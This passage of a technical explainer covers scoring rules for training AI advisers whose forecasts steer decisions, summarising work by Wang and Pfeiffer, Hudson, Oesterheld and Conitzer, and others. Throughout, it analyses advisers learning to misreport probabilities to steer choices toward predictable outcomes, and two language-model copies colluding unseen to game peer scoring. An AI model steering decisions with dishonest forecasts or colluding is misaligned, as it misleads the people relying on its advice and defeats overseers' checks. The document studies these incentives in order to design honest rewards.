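The table covers only one pair of priors, but the adviser has to use the same weights for every pair. In some rounds the two urns are almost tied, and even a tiny lie changes the choice. Averaged over all rounds, the gain from a small lie is proportional to its size, while the loss of accuracy is proportional to its square. A slight lie therefore scores better than honesty, and the advisers that seemed honest may have been slightly dishonest. A larger lie loses more in all the rounds where B stays ahead, until it is so large that B hardly ever does. Training that starts near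 honesty would probably stop at the slight lie. But because the starting weights are random, some advisers begin with a strongly negative weight and are already past this dip in score. This fits Wang and Pfeiffer's observation that the strategy an adviser learned depended on its starting weights.

The failure to find the bigger lie was lucky for the decision-maker. After a blue ball from A, that lie would have led them to open an urn with a 33% chance of being good instead of one with a 70% chance.

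### Three advisers without random choice

Three advisers reporting in sequence learned a different strategy. Each adviser drew one ball from a randomly chosen urn, and the decision-maker again opened the urn with the higher final report. The first adviser learned to report too high a probability for both urns, including the one it hadn't drawn from. It exaggerated most after drawing a red ball, but it also reported more than Bayes' rule supports after a blue one. The second and third advisers learned to correct this. The final reports were about as accurate as with random choice, and the decision-maker found good urns about as often.

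The three advisers earned similar amounts under the 90/10 rule, but now the first earned far more than the others. Wang and Pfeiffer attribute this to the first adviser learning that the decision-maker will open the urn with the highest report, so it gains by raising both reports.

An adviser can earn reward without seeing any evidence when only the chosen action is scored. Suppose, in a smaller example, that two urns each have a prior probability of 0.5 of being good. The first adviser draws nothing, and the second draws one ball from a random urn and reports honestly. If the ball is red, the decision-maker opens that urn, and if it is blue, the other one. The opened urn is good with probability 7/12. The first adviser is scored only on the opened urn, so its best report for both urns is 7/12 instead of 0.5. Its expected reward is then 0.014, half of the two advisers' total of 0.028.

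The first adviser accurately reports the chance that an urn is good if the decision-maker ends up opening it, but the report should give the posterior. Later advisers' evidence makes the reported chance higher than the posterior. Dividing the score by the probability of the action removes this bias, because each urn then counts equally on average, whether or not later evidence favours it.

The accurate final reports depend on all three advisers having learned together. The second and third advisers' weights correct for the first adviser's exaggeration. If a developer replaced the first adviser with an honest one, the others would still make that correction. The first adviser's report would also mislead anyone who used it alone.

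### From twelve weights to a language model

The results with random choice generalise better than those without it. With random choice, the advisers learned to be honest because honesty maximises the expected reward, and the proof holds for advisers of any size. Without it, most single advisers stayed honest only because training failed to find a dishonest strategy with a higher expected reward, so a more effective training method could make them less honest.

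A larger adviser might find the lie more easily. An adviser with 12 weights has to lower its report for B by the same amount in log-odds after every red ball from A, which loses reward without changing the choice when B is far ahead. A language model could compare the two urns first and lie only when that would change the decision, avoiding the loss that made the lie harder for the small advisers to find. Because it writes its reports as text, it can also jump from 70% to 30% in a single sample without passing through the values in between. If its reasoning includes working out how the reward depends on the choice, it could find the best lie directly.

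However, a language model that starts out reporting honestly may never try the lie. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with confidence rewards, the same faulty reward ruined accuracy on one dataset and did no visible harm on another, so a few honest training runs don't establish that a reward is sound. It is safer to calculate whether lying would increase the expected reward, which takes only the posteriors, the scoring rule and the decision rule.

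Other features of the simulation make honesty easier to learn than in practice. The adviser knows the correct prior, the evidence is independent, the outcome appears immediately, and 12 weights are enough to express the exact posterior. A language model that forecasts the effects of two medical treatments has none of these advantages. Its honest errors could easily be larger than the small distortion needed to change a close decision, which would make deliberate distortion hard to detect. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest searching for the most profitable strategy with global optimisation instead of small steps. This would show what a capable adviser could gain, but they note that it takes much more computation.

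## Scoring against something the decision cannot change

Choosing actions at random and reweighting the scores removes the adviser's incentive to steer the decision, but other methods do this while letting the decision-maker always take the action that looks best. The adviser can forecast something that will be observed whatever the decision is, or it can compete with a rival whose score depends on the same outcome. More generally, a developer can keep each adviser's report out of the process that determines that adviser's reward.

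### Forecasting the decision-maker's own evidence

In Wang and Pfeiffer's 2023 work on proxies, the decision-maker draws her own ball from one of the two urns and keeps its colour secret. For each urn, the advisers forecast the chance that a ball she draws from it is red, rather than whether the urn is good. After the last report she reveals her ball, and each adviser earns the amount by which its forecast for the urn it came from improved on the previous forecast. She then combines the final forecasts with her own ball and opens the urn that looks better. Her ball is a proxy because it is correlated with the urn's type and she can check it whichever urn she opens.

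If an urn is good with probability $p$, the chance $r$ of drawing a red ball from it is

$$r = \tfrac{2}{3}\,p + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(1-p) = \frac{1+p}{3},$$

so the decision-maker can recover $p$ as $3r - 1$. After one red ball, $p$ is 2/3 and the correct forecast for her ball is 5/9.

Wang and Pfeiffer give an example with two advisers, in which urn 1 is bad and urn 2 is good. The first adviser draws a red ball from urn 1 and raises its forecast for that urn from 1/2 to 5/9. The second draws a red ball from urn 2 and does the same there. The decision-maker has drawn a blue ball from urn 1, which cancels the red one, so she correctly opens urn 2. The first adviser loses 0.059 under the Brier score, because its honest forecast made a blue ball look less likely. The second earns nothing, because her ball came from the other urn. Both rewards would have been the same if she had opened urn 1. (Wang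 and Pfeiffer print 0.67 for both forecasts, but that is the probability that the urn is good. An adviser that reported it as the chance of a red ball would earn less on average than one that stayed at 1/2.)

The proxy weakens the reward for good evidence. When her ball comes from urn 1, the first adviser's honest forecast earns an average of $(5/9 - 1/2)^2$, or 0.003. If the program could score the urn's type directly, the same evidence would earn 0.028. An error of 0.01 in $r$ also produces an error of 0.03 in $p$, so the adviser needs about nine times as many scored rounds to estimate $p$ equally well, and her ball can be used to score the forecast for only one urn per round. A proxy this weak doesn't make training faster, but it saves the decision-maker from deliberately opening the worse urn and provides the reward immediately, which matters when the real outcome takes months to appear.

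### Training the decision-maker as well

In the simulation, the decision-maker also learns by policy gradient. The advisers' update is the same as before, except that the score now depends on her ball. Her own inputs $z$ are her ball and the final forecasts in log-odds. Her weights turn them into a preference $m_a$ for each urn, and she opens urn $a$ with probability

$$d_a = \frac{e^{m_a}}{\sum_b e^{m_b}}.$$

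If the opened urn's outcome is $y$ and her baseline is $B$, the updates to her weights are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{opened urn } a:&\quad z\,(y-B)\,(1-d_a),\\
\text{any other urn } b:&\quad -z\,(y-B)\,d_b.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose she is indifferent between the urns, her baseline is 0.5, and she opens a good one. The updates are then $+0.25z$ for the opened urn and $-0.25z$ for the other, so she becomes more likely to open the same urn when she next sees similar inputs. She chooses randomly only to learn. The advisers' rewards don't depend on her choice, so she can switch to always opening the better-looking urn once she has learned to read the forecasts.

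With three advisers, the error in the final forecasts levelled off after about 5 million steps. The decision-maker then found good urns as often as a Bayesian who saw all four balls.

This shows that the advisers' evidence reached the decision-maker, but it is a weak test of whether she learned to combine it with her own. If both urns start with even odds, the Bayesian finds a good urn 62.0% of the time, compared with 58.3% for someone who sees only one ball. But a decision-maker who ignored her own ball and used only the advisers' three would also find one 62.0% of the time. Each ball favours one of the urns, so three balls always produce a majority, and a fourth can at most turn it into a tie.

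The method assumes that, once the urn's type is fixed, the decision-maker's evidence is independent of the advisers'. This assumption can fail if the two sets of evidence share a source of error. Suppose a clinic uses a scan as the proxy for a disease, and one scanner often gives false positives. An adviser that knows which scanner each patient will use gets a higher reward by predicting those false positives, so it gives higher forecasts for that scanner's patients even though they are no more likely to be ill. The clinic would then overestimate their risk unless it corrected for the scanner. The decision-maker also has to reveal her evidence truthfully and keep the reports from influencing it. For example, a doctor who reads the adviser's forecast before interpreting an ambiguous scan may interpret the scan to match the forecast.

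### Taking the proxy from other advisers

If the decision-maker has no evidence of her own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest taking the proxy from one of the advisers. She gives that adviser a share of her own payoff, which gives it a reason to announce its ball truthfully. The other advisers forecast the announcement. She must wait for the outcome to pay the first adviser, but she can pay the others before then.

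Another version needs no outcome. Two advisers act as peers, and each announces the colour of its ball and earns a reward if the announcements match. On its own, this would reward them for always saying "red". Wang and Pfeiffer use a correction that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013, which penalises blind agreement using the peers' announcements in other rounds. One simple form subtracts the rate of agreement expected by chance. If good and bad urns are equally common and both peers draw from the same urn, the average rewards are as follows.

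| What both peers do | Rate of agreement | Agreement by chance | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce the true colour | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Always say "red" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Announce the opposite colour | 0.556 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| Say "red" in odd rounds and "blue" in even rounds | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The correction removes the reward for always saying "red", but it can't distinguish honest peers from peers that both reverse the colours. A decision-maker who believed the reversed announcements would tend to open the worse urn.

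The last row is more worrying, because advisers who agree on an irrelevant pattern receive nine times as much reward as honest ones. If the forecasting advisers also know the pattern, they can predict every announcement and share an improvement of 0.25 in the Brier score, about eighty times the reward of an honest adviser with one red ball. Their final forecasts would then contain no information about the urns. Human advisers would have to arrange this in secret, but two copies of a language model might learn to do it without communicating, by basing their announcements on something they both see, such as the length of the question.

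Wang and Pfeiffer say the decision-maker must prevent the peers from colluding with each other or with the forecasters, but they don't explain how. They also simulated only the version in which she has her own ball.

### Scoring advisers against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) still scores forecasts against the real outcome, but changes what the program subtracts from the score. Two or more advisers forecast the result of every action, and the decision-maker chooses an action. Each adviser then earns its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards always add up to zero.

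*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), the conference version, uses the example of an intensive care unit. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying with ordinary care and a 20% chance with extra care. If a single adviser reports both risks honestly, the unit provides extra care and the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the adviser claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the unit provides ordinary care, where deaths are easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

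Now suppose that two advisers report $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the chosen action, whose true risk is $p$. The first adviser's expected reward is

$$\begin{aligned}
&-(q_1-p)^2 - p(1-p) + (q_2-p)^2 + p(1-p)\\
&\qquad = (q_2-p)^2 - (q_1-p)^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The term $p(1-p)$, which made predictable actions attractive, cancels. If the second adviser is honest, the first can earn at most zero on average, whichever action the unit takes, so it gains nothing by steering the decision. If both advisers claim that the risk with extra care is 95%, either can gain by correcting its report to 20%. The unit then provides extra care, and the honest adviser earns $0.75^2$, or about 0.56, on average, while the other loses the same amount.

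The baseline here deliberately depends on the chosen action, so that the best possible reward is equal for every action. This dependence was a mistake earlier, when it undid the reweighting of random choices.

### Acting on conflicting forecasts

A correction helps only if the decision-maker acts on it. If the unit always believed the more pessimistic forecast and both advisers were falsely pessimistic about extra care, neither could change the unit's decision by telling the truth alone, so both could keep lying without loss. Hudson considers several decision rules that avoid this problem.

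| Decision rule | What the decision-maker does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | For each action, believes the more favourable forecast, then takes the best action | Ignores half the information when advisers disagree |
| Average | Averages the forecasts for each action, then takes the best action | With three or more advisers, a shared lie can survive |
| Random adviser | Picks an adviser at random and follows its forecasts | May follow the less accurate adviser |
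| Disagreement-seeking | Takes an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one | Tiny errors can lead to an arbitrary action |

Averaging the advisers' reports can lead the decision-maker to open the worse urn. Suppose urn A is good with probability 2/3 and urn B with probability 0.7, but two of three advisers report 2/3 for A and 0.1 for B. Even if the third reports 0 for A and 1 for B, the averages are 0.44 for A and 0.40 for B, so the decision-maker opens A. With only two advisers, either can always expose the other's lie.

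The first three rules are quasi-strictly proper, the first and third for any number of advisers and the second, averaging, for two. With several advisers, this means honest reporting is an equilibrium (no adviser can gain by changing only its own report), and in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the advisers forecast it accurately. Advisers gain nothing by lying about the other actions, but they may not be penalized for it. The disagreement-seeking rule is strictly proper, so equilibrium also requires honest reports about the other actions, but the proof assumes that advisers know the exact probabilities.

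Competition also limits how far advisers can misreport the actions not taken. Suppose both advisers correctly forecast 0.7 for B, but one reports 0.3 for A instead of 2/3. Under the optimistic rule, the other can get the decision-maker to open A by reporting 0.71 for it, and earn 0.13. This threat keeps forecasts for A between about 0.63 and 0.70. If an urn is good with probability 0.2, however, an adviser can safely report anything from 0 to 0.7, because a rival would have to exaggerate too much to profit from getting it opened. The forecasts are therefore reliable only for alternatives nearly as good as the one chosen.

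The score $2qy - q^2$ keeps a single adviser honest about the chosen action, but the developer has to specify which outcomes are good. That is easy for urns but hard for a treatment with dozens of possible side effects. Hudson's score treats all outcomes alike and leaves the preferences to the decision-maker. Hudson proves that, among scores with this symmetry, only zero-sum ones can be quasi-strictly proper, so developers can't expect ordinary accuracy training to produce honest conditional forecasts by default.

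The decision-maker can avoid comparing every action directly by splitting the actions into two groups, asking what would happen if she chose from each, and repeating the process within the better group. With 1,024 treatments, this takes ten comparisons.

### Testing the competition

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. The training gradient included the effect of the adviser's report on the decision, so the adviser could easily learn to manipulate that decision. Without competition, the adviser forecast the outcomes of the chosen actions very accurately, but its accuracy over all actions rose, then fell sharply. The decision-maker's payoff stopped improving at about the same point. With competition, accuracy over all actions and the payoff both kept rising.

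Hudson created the rival in two ways. One was a frozen copy that gave identical forecasts. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from one model. When Hudson started from an adviser that had already learned to manipulate, the dropout version removed the manipulation faster and more fully than the identical copy. It even did better than training in which the report couldn't affect the decision.

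The identical copy's success follows almost directly from the algebra. If the two forecasts are equal, their scores cancel for every action, and the part of the gradient that rewards steering is zero. The dropout result is stronger evidence because the forecasts differed. But the decision-maker chose randomly, with better actions more likely, so the main experiments didn't test the deterministic choice that the theorem is about. In a robustness check, Hudson let the decision-maker choose only among actions with above-median expected payoffs and found no major change.

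The theorem assumes that all the advisers know the same true probabilities. Return to the two urns, and suppose that only the first adviser has seen the red ball from A. It knows that A is good with probability 2/3, while its rival honestly reports 0.5. Both report 0.7 for B. If the first adviser is honest, the decision-maker opens B and both earn zero. If it reports 0.71 for A, she opens A, and the adviser earns

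$$(0.5-0.667)^2 - (0.71-0.667)^2 \approx 0.026.$$

An uninformed rival's forecast is the prior, so subtracting the rival's score restores the adviser's incentive to steer towards urns it knows more about.

The obvious remedy is to use two copies of one model with the same evidence, which Hudson thinks makes the assumption less worrying. The dropout experiment gives some support, but random differences between two versions of a model are not the same as lasting knowledge that only one adviser has. Hudson leaves open the case where the advisers have unequal information.

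Collusion is less attractive here than among peers because no agreement can raise both rewards, but a shared lie doesn't lower them either. If both advisers gain from extra sales of a drug, they can both exaggerate its benefits and still score zero. Either could earn more by breaking the agreement, but two copies of a model may always report the same thing, so neither exposes the other. During training, the developer can prevent this by holding the rival's report fixed while computing each update, as Hudson did, but nothing enforces that separation if the copies later learn to coordinate.

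### Keeping the report out of its own reward

Della Penna states a more general condition, called settlement factorisation. A label is whatever the program compares a report with to compute the reward, such as an outcome, a proxy or a judge's verdict. The condition allows the decision to depend on every report, but once the decision, the other advisers' evidence and any outside data are fixed, an adviser's own report must have no further effect on its label.

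Suppose a company asks several providers how they would move its software to a new system. If one language model reads the proposals, picks a provider and later judges whether the work succeeded, the winner's confident proposal may influence that judgement as well as the choice. A factorised process would base the judgement on hidden tests and later audits. It would also reduce each proposal to a standard record of its claims, so persuasive wording couldn't affect the decision or the payment.

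In practice some influence usually remains. For a yes/no label, let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap between the actual chance of a "yes" and the chance under a reference process that meets the condition. Let $L$ be the largest change in reward when the label flips, and $D$ the most that an adviser could gain from the decision itself. Della Penna proves that a lie remains unprofitable if the expected reward it loses under the reference process is greater than

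$$D + 2L\varepsilon.$$

The factor of two is there because a biased judge can both lower the reward for the honest report and raise the reward for the lie.

Suppose an adviser has drawn one ball and may report only 1/3 or 2/3. The wrong report loses 1/9 under the Brier score, and flipping the label changes the reward by 1/3. If the adviser has no other interest in the decision, honesty is guaranteed as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. The guarantee is much weaker if the adviser may report any probability, because a lie of size $d$ loses only $d^2$. With $L$ at its maximum of 1 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, the guarantee covers only lies larger than 0.14. Della Penna's main condition requires even the smallest lie to lose more than $D + 2L\varepsilon$, so it can't hold for freely chosen probabilities if there is any leakage.

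Larger rewards can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but they don't help against leakage, because the gain from influencing the label grows at the same rate. Randomly auditing cases with the reference process does help, provided the adviser can't predict or influence which cases are audited. If the judge's $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, auditing just over a third of cases brings the effective $\varepsilon$ below the 1/6 limit in the example.

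Della Penna also shows why scoring an adviser against other advisers' reports can be better than scoring it against the group's decision. Suppose 21 advisers each have evidence that is right two thirds of the time, and the decision follows the majority. One report rarely changes the majority, so if rewards depend only on the decision and the outcome, honesty can add at most 5.4% of the largest possible reward. Rewarding an adviser for matching the majority of the other 20 raises that gain to 29%. However, this method requires the other 20 to report honestly and, like scoring with two peers, is vulnerable to collusion and shared errors.

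Factorisation alone doesn't stop an adviser from steering the decision. In the original two-urn problem, the report can't change the type of the opened urn, so the process is perfectly factorised ($\varepsilon$ is zero), yet the adviser still gains by lying about B. Della Penna therefore adds a condition for ordinary proper scoring, called action-neutrality, which requires that the report not affect the distribution of the label even through the decision. That condition fails whenever the decision-maker follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action. The developer then needs a proxy, random choice or competition to remove the incentive to steer, and factorisation can only protect that solution from a judge whom the report might influence.

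## Paying the adviser from the result of the decision

Random choice, proxies and competition all remove the adviser's incentive to influence the decision. Payoff sharing instead gives the adviser part of the decision-maker's gain, so the adviser earns the most when the decision-maker takes the best action.

### A share of the payoff

In the two-urn problem, suppose a good urn is worth 1 to the decision-maker, a bad one is worth 0, and the adviser gets a tenth of that value. Urn A is good with probability 2/3 and urn B with probability 0.7. Honest reports lead the decision-maker to choose B and earn the adviser 0.070 on average. A lie that moves the choice to A earns 0.067 on average, so the lie that raised the adviser's reward under the earlier scores now lowers it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives the example of a firm that hires a consultant for a major decision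 and gives the consultant a fixed share of the firm at the outset. The firm doesn't need to choose at random or hire a second consultant.

Paying the adviser a fixed share of the decision's payoff rewards reports that lead to the right action, even if the reported probability is wrong. Suppose a clinic treats patients whenever the reported probability of disease is above 0.4. For a patient whose true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.41 and 0.99 both lead to treatment and earn the same reward. The clinic therefore can't use the reports for anything else, such as deciding which of two patients should get the last bed. Averaging the payoff over many thresholds would give a strictly proper score, but this clinic has only one threshold.

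Sampling noise makes this worse by pushing reports away from the threshold. Suppose the clinic's loss is 0.4 for treating a healthy patient and 0.6 for failing to treat an ill one. If the true probability of illness is 0.45, treating is better by 0.05 on average. If the adviser's reports centre on 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, about 34% fall below the treatment threshold of 0.4, and the missed treatments lower the expected payoff by 0.017. Centring the reports on 0.6 reduces this drop to 0.003. The policy gradient therefore raises reports just above the threshold and lowers those just below it, until the samples rarely cross it.

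### Selling shares at rising prices

Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which scores reward an adviser for both recommending the best action and honestly forecasting its outcome. In their setting, the decision-maker follows the adviser's recommendation, and the adviser's reward depends on the forecast and the actual outcome.

They prove that such a score can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected payoff. Suppose a full recovery is worth 1, a partial one 0.5 and no recovery 0. Drug X always gives a partial recovery. Drug Y gives a full recovery 60% of the time and none otherwise, so its expected payoff is higher, at 0.6 against 0.5. If the adviser earns a Brier score for its forecast of the three outcomes, scaled so that a perfect forecast earns 1, it expects 1 for recommending X and only 0.52 for recommending Y. It therefore does better by recommending the worse drug,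 because that drug's outcome is easier to predict.

The general argument has three steps. Let $V(P)$ be the adviser's expected score when it recommends an action whose outcomes follow the distribution $P$ and forecasts those outcomes honestly.

1. A better action must never earn less than a worse one, so $V$ can't fall when the expected payoff rises.
2. If two distributions have the same expected payoff, a tiny improvement to either makes it the better one. Neither can therefore have a clearly higher $V$, which means that $V$ depends only on the expected payoff.
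3. For a fixed forecast $\hat P$, the expected score is a linear function of the true distribution. It never exceeds $V$, and it equals $V$ when the truth is $\hat P$. Among distributions with the same expected payoff, $V$ is constant, and a linear function that touches a constant from below at an interior point must equal it everywhere. The adviser therefore loses nothing by reporting $\hat P$ instead of the truth, as long as both have the same expected payoff.

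For an urn worth 1 if good and 0 if bad, the expected payoff is the probability of a good urn, so the restriction does no harm. With $q$ for the reported expected payoff and $y$ for the actual one, the scores that qualify are

$$S(q,y) = F(q) + F'(q)\,(y-q),$$

where $F$ is convex and never falls. (This leaves out a complication in the full theorem, which allows the decision-maker to have private evidence.) The formula is the one for ordinary proper scores, with the extra condition that $F$ must not fall. The Brier score fails this condition, but choosing $F(q) = q^2$ satisfies it and gives $2qy - q^2$, the score that kept a single adviser honest about the chosen urn. For a yes/no outcome, this equals $y - (q-y)^2$, so it is also the RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues use for answers with confidences.

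Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret these scores as sales of shares in the decision-maker's project. Suppose each share pays 1 if the opened urn is good. The price starts at 0 and rises steadily by 0.5 for every share bought. An adviser that recommends B buys until the price reaches 0.7, getting 1.4 shares for a total of 0.49. It earns $1.4y - 0.49$, which is $2qy - q^2$ at $q = 0.7$. The number of shares reveals the adviser's probability, and owning them gives it a reason to recommend the better urn. The prices must be the same whichever urn it recommends.

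The adviser must never hold a negative number of shares, because it would then profit from recommending a bad urn. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the same restriction applies with several advisers, unless some of them can make claims that the others can't overrule. Traders in an ordinary prediction market can bet against an event, but here no adviser may profit from the project's failure.

The reward can only partly reflect an adviser's contribution, because two pieces of evidence that lead to the same expected payoff must earn the same expected reward, even if one changed the decision and the other confirmed it. An adviser with worthless evidence can still earn a positive reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each adviser's shares according to the expected value of its information. When a developer trains a single adviser, subtracting a baseline that depends only on the evidence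 removes most of the unearned reward from the update.

### A small accuracy score on top of the payoff

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Suppose many Covid-19 cases are certain without social distancing and impossible with it, and a government imposes distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. A forecast above one half is then wrong because distancing prevents the cases, and any lower forecast is wrong because the cases occur. The forecaster can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each action, 100% without distancing and 0% with it, and these are correct whatever the government does.

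This works only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome except through the action. This condition can fail in medicine if patients take a drug more reliably after hearing that it usually works.

Boeken and colleagues start from the adviser's share of the payoff, which is proper but not strictly proper, and add a small accuracy score:

$$R = U(a,y) + \Delta\,S(q_a,y).$$

Here $U$ is the decision-maker's payoff from action $a$ and outcome $y$, and $S$ is a strictly proper score for the forecast of the chosen action's outcome. Both lie between 0 and 1. The weight $\Delta$ must be smaller than the difference in expected payoff between any two actions. An adviser that steers the decision-maker to a worse action therefore loses more than $\Delta$ in expected payoff and gains at most $\Delta$ from the accuracy score. It does best by leading the decision-maker to the best action, and the accuracy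 score rewards it for forecasting that action's outcome honestly.

Suppose drug A cures half of a clinic's patients. Drug B cures all of them but has lasting side effects, so the clinic values a cure at 1 with A and at 0.44 with B. The expected payoffs are 0.50 and 0.44, and a weight of 0.05 is below the gap of 0.06. If the adviser claims that A cures only 40% of patients, the clinic switches to B. With $1-(q-y)^2$ as the accuracy score, the adviser's expected rewards are:

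| Reward | Honest reports, clinic uses A | A reported at 40%, clinic uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff only | 0.500 | 0.440 |
| Payoff plus accuracy score | 1.250 | 1.440 |
| Payoff plus 0.05 times accuracy score | 0.538 | 0.490 |

The full accuracy score was safe with the urns because every good urn was worth the same. Here a cure is worth less with B, so forecasting cures is no longer the same as forecasting payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem shows that no strict reward for such forecasts works for all beliefs, including those that put actions nearly in a tie. Boeken and colleagues avoid the theorem by assuming that near ties don't occur.

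A small weight gives a weak training signal. If the adviser reports 0.6 for drug A instead of 0.5, its expected reward falls by $0.05 \times 0.01$, or 0.0005, while the payoff varies between 0 and 1 by chance. A program that compared the average rewards of the two reports on separate patients would need about two million patients for each report to reduce the standard error to the size of the difference. In a simulator, the program can score both reports against the same outcome, so the payoff cancels whenever both lead to the same drug. A developer might want to enlarge the small differences that remain by dividing them by the group's standard deviation, but that would bring back the drift towards 0 and 1.

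For yes/no outcomes and the Brier score, the weight can be four times as large as the theorem allows. An honest forecast has an expected accuracy score of at least 0.75, so the adviser can gain at most a quarter of the weight by steering the decision. With a gap just above 0.05, a weight of 0.2 is therefore safe. The larger weight multiplies the signal by four and divides the required number of patients by sixteen.

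The same calculation shows that the harm is limited when the developer doesn't know how much the options' payoffs differ. The adviser gains by steering only if the difference is less than a quarter of the weight. With a weight of 0.2, it might steer the clinic to the worse drug in close cases, but the clinic would lose less than 0.05 on average each time.

The combined reward still doesn't elicit honest forecasts for actions not taken. In the drug example, the adviser could report any probability of a cure with B, since A would remain the better choice.

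Boeken and colleagues also suggest changing the accuracy score so that predictable actions no longer earn more. They do this by subtracting an estimate of $p(1-p)$, the part of the expected Brier penalty that favours predictable actions. If $n$ patients with the same evidence take the same drug and a fraction $\hat p$ recover, the program can use the penalty

$$(q-\hat p)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1},$$

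which averages exactly $(q-p)^2$. An honest forecast then has an expected penalty of 0 for every drug, so a developer could combine it with the payoff at any weight. The method needs at least two comparable outcomes for each drug in use, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for an event that happens only once.

### Scoring the forecasts that readers make

When a language model writes a page of text instead of a single probability, the decision depends on what the reader concludes from the text. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, would ideally reward the model with the payoff from the reader's decision. They consider this too difficult because it would require tracing how what people learn from a text affects their later decisions. Their early alternative is to score the probabilities that a reader gives after reading the text.

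They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open language model, in two steps. In the first, the original model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic, and a larger model combined them into one summary. The summary expressed high confidence in claims that appeared in most of the paragraphs and low confidence in rarer ones. The small model then learned to write such summaries directly.

In the second step, the model wrote a paragraph in reply to a trivia question that another language model had reworded as a writing request. A simulated reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model's reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. Because the reader rated each answer separately, its probabilities could add to more than 1. The logarithmic score alone would have rewarded text that made every answer look certain, so Band and colleagues added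 a penalty for totals other than 1. They also penalised the model for moving too far from its starting point, to stop it from exploiting the reader's mistakes.

The table gives the calibration error of the readers' forecasts. Reinforcement learning trained the comparison model to include correct answers but did not reward it for expressing doubt.

| Questions and readers | Correctness reward | First step only | Both steps |
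|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated readers | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| Science exams, simulated readers | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
| Biomedicine, simulated readers | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |

Human readers' accuracy was similar with all three models, between 57% and 60%. Most of the improvement in readers' calibration came from the first step, which uses no scoring rule. The reward improved it further, and this effect carried over to the science questions. But an error of 0.342 on biomedical questions is far too large for a doctor to rely on the text.

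The close match between human and simulated readers is weak evidence about how people interpret phrases like "I'm fairly sure", or how they combine the text with their own knowledge. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages. A person who reads "75% confidence" and writes down 75% will agree with almost any simulated reader.

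### Rewarding correct acceptance and rejection

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), another early method, reduces the reader's decision to accepting or rejecting an answer. One language model, the speaker, answers trivia questions, and a second, the listener, judges how likely it is to accept each answer. The listener sees the speaker's text with the answer itself removed, so it has to judge by the wording. Training ranks accepted correct answers and rejected wrong answers highest, rejected correct answers lower, and accepted wrong answers lowest. The speaker learns through DPO from about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

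Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested one of the models by having people accept or reject its answers to 100 questions. The researchers left out questions whose answers the people already knew.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Correct answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answer rejected | 10 | 24 |

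The number of wrong answers people accepted fell by almost half, with hardly any loss of correct ones, and the change was statistically significant. But only five people took part, so the result may not hold for other readers. The trained model also gave no answer much more often, for 25% of questions in the automated test compared with 0.8% before training. Not answering helps prevent mistakes, but it isn't the same as expressing the right degree of confidence.

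LACIE has the same weakness as paying the adviser a fixed share of the payoff. If the listener would accept both "I'm fairly sure" and "I'm certain", training doesn't favor either phrase. The order of preferences implies that the listener should accept an answer only if its chance of being correct exceeds some threshold above one half, but doesn't determine that threshold. The trained model was sometimes needlessly emphatic. For example, it gave the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor with 100% confidence and added "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this tone off-putting, and that preferring rejected correct answers to accepted wrong ones may not suit every application.

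Later work again uses the consequences of advice in training. In *RLHS* (2025), evaluators rate the model's advice only after seeing a simulation of what would happen if a user followed it. In three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this led to better results for users than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. Immediate ratings can reward advice for winning approval regardless of its result. Simulated consequences reduce this problem only if the simulation is accurate, and *RLHS* notes that a simple simulation may miss how events unfold over several stages.

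### When the real reader differs from the simulated one

A model trained through a simulated reader learns to compensate for that reader's habits. Suppose the simulated reader is sceptical and moves every stated probability halfway towards 0.5. If the true probability is 2/3, the model has to write 5/6 for this reader to believe 2/3. A real reader who takes the text literally will believe 5/6 and, if the threshold for acting is 0.8, will act when they shouldn't. If the true probability is 0.9, even a stated probability of 1 brings the sceptical reader only to 0.75, so the model learns to state 1 for everything from 0.75 upwards. The simulated reader's forecasts may therefore look well calibrated even though the probabilities in the text are too extreme.

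Checking the stated probabilities against outcomes would show this exaggeration, but not how people use the advice. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) argues that measuring calibration is often not enough to understand overreliance, and points to research that measures people's behaviour directly.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) goes further and fits the advice to the person who receives it. An expert such as a radiologist first makes a decision alone, and the system may then recommend a different one. The system uses records of the expert's past behaviour to estimate how likely the expert is to accept contradictory advice, given how confident the expert and the system each are. It offers advice only when that advice is accurate and convincing enough to be worth the expert's time.

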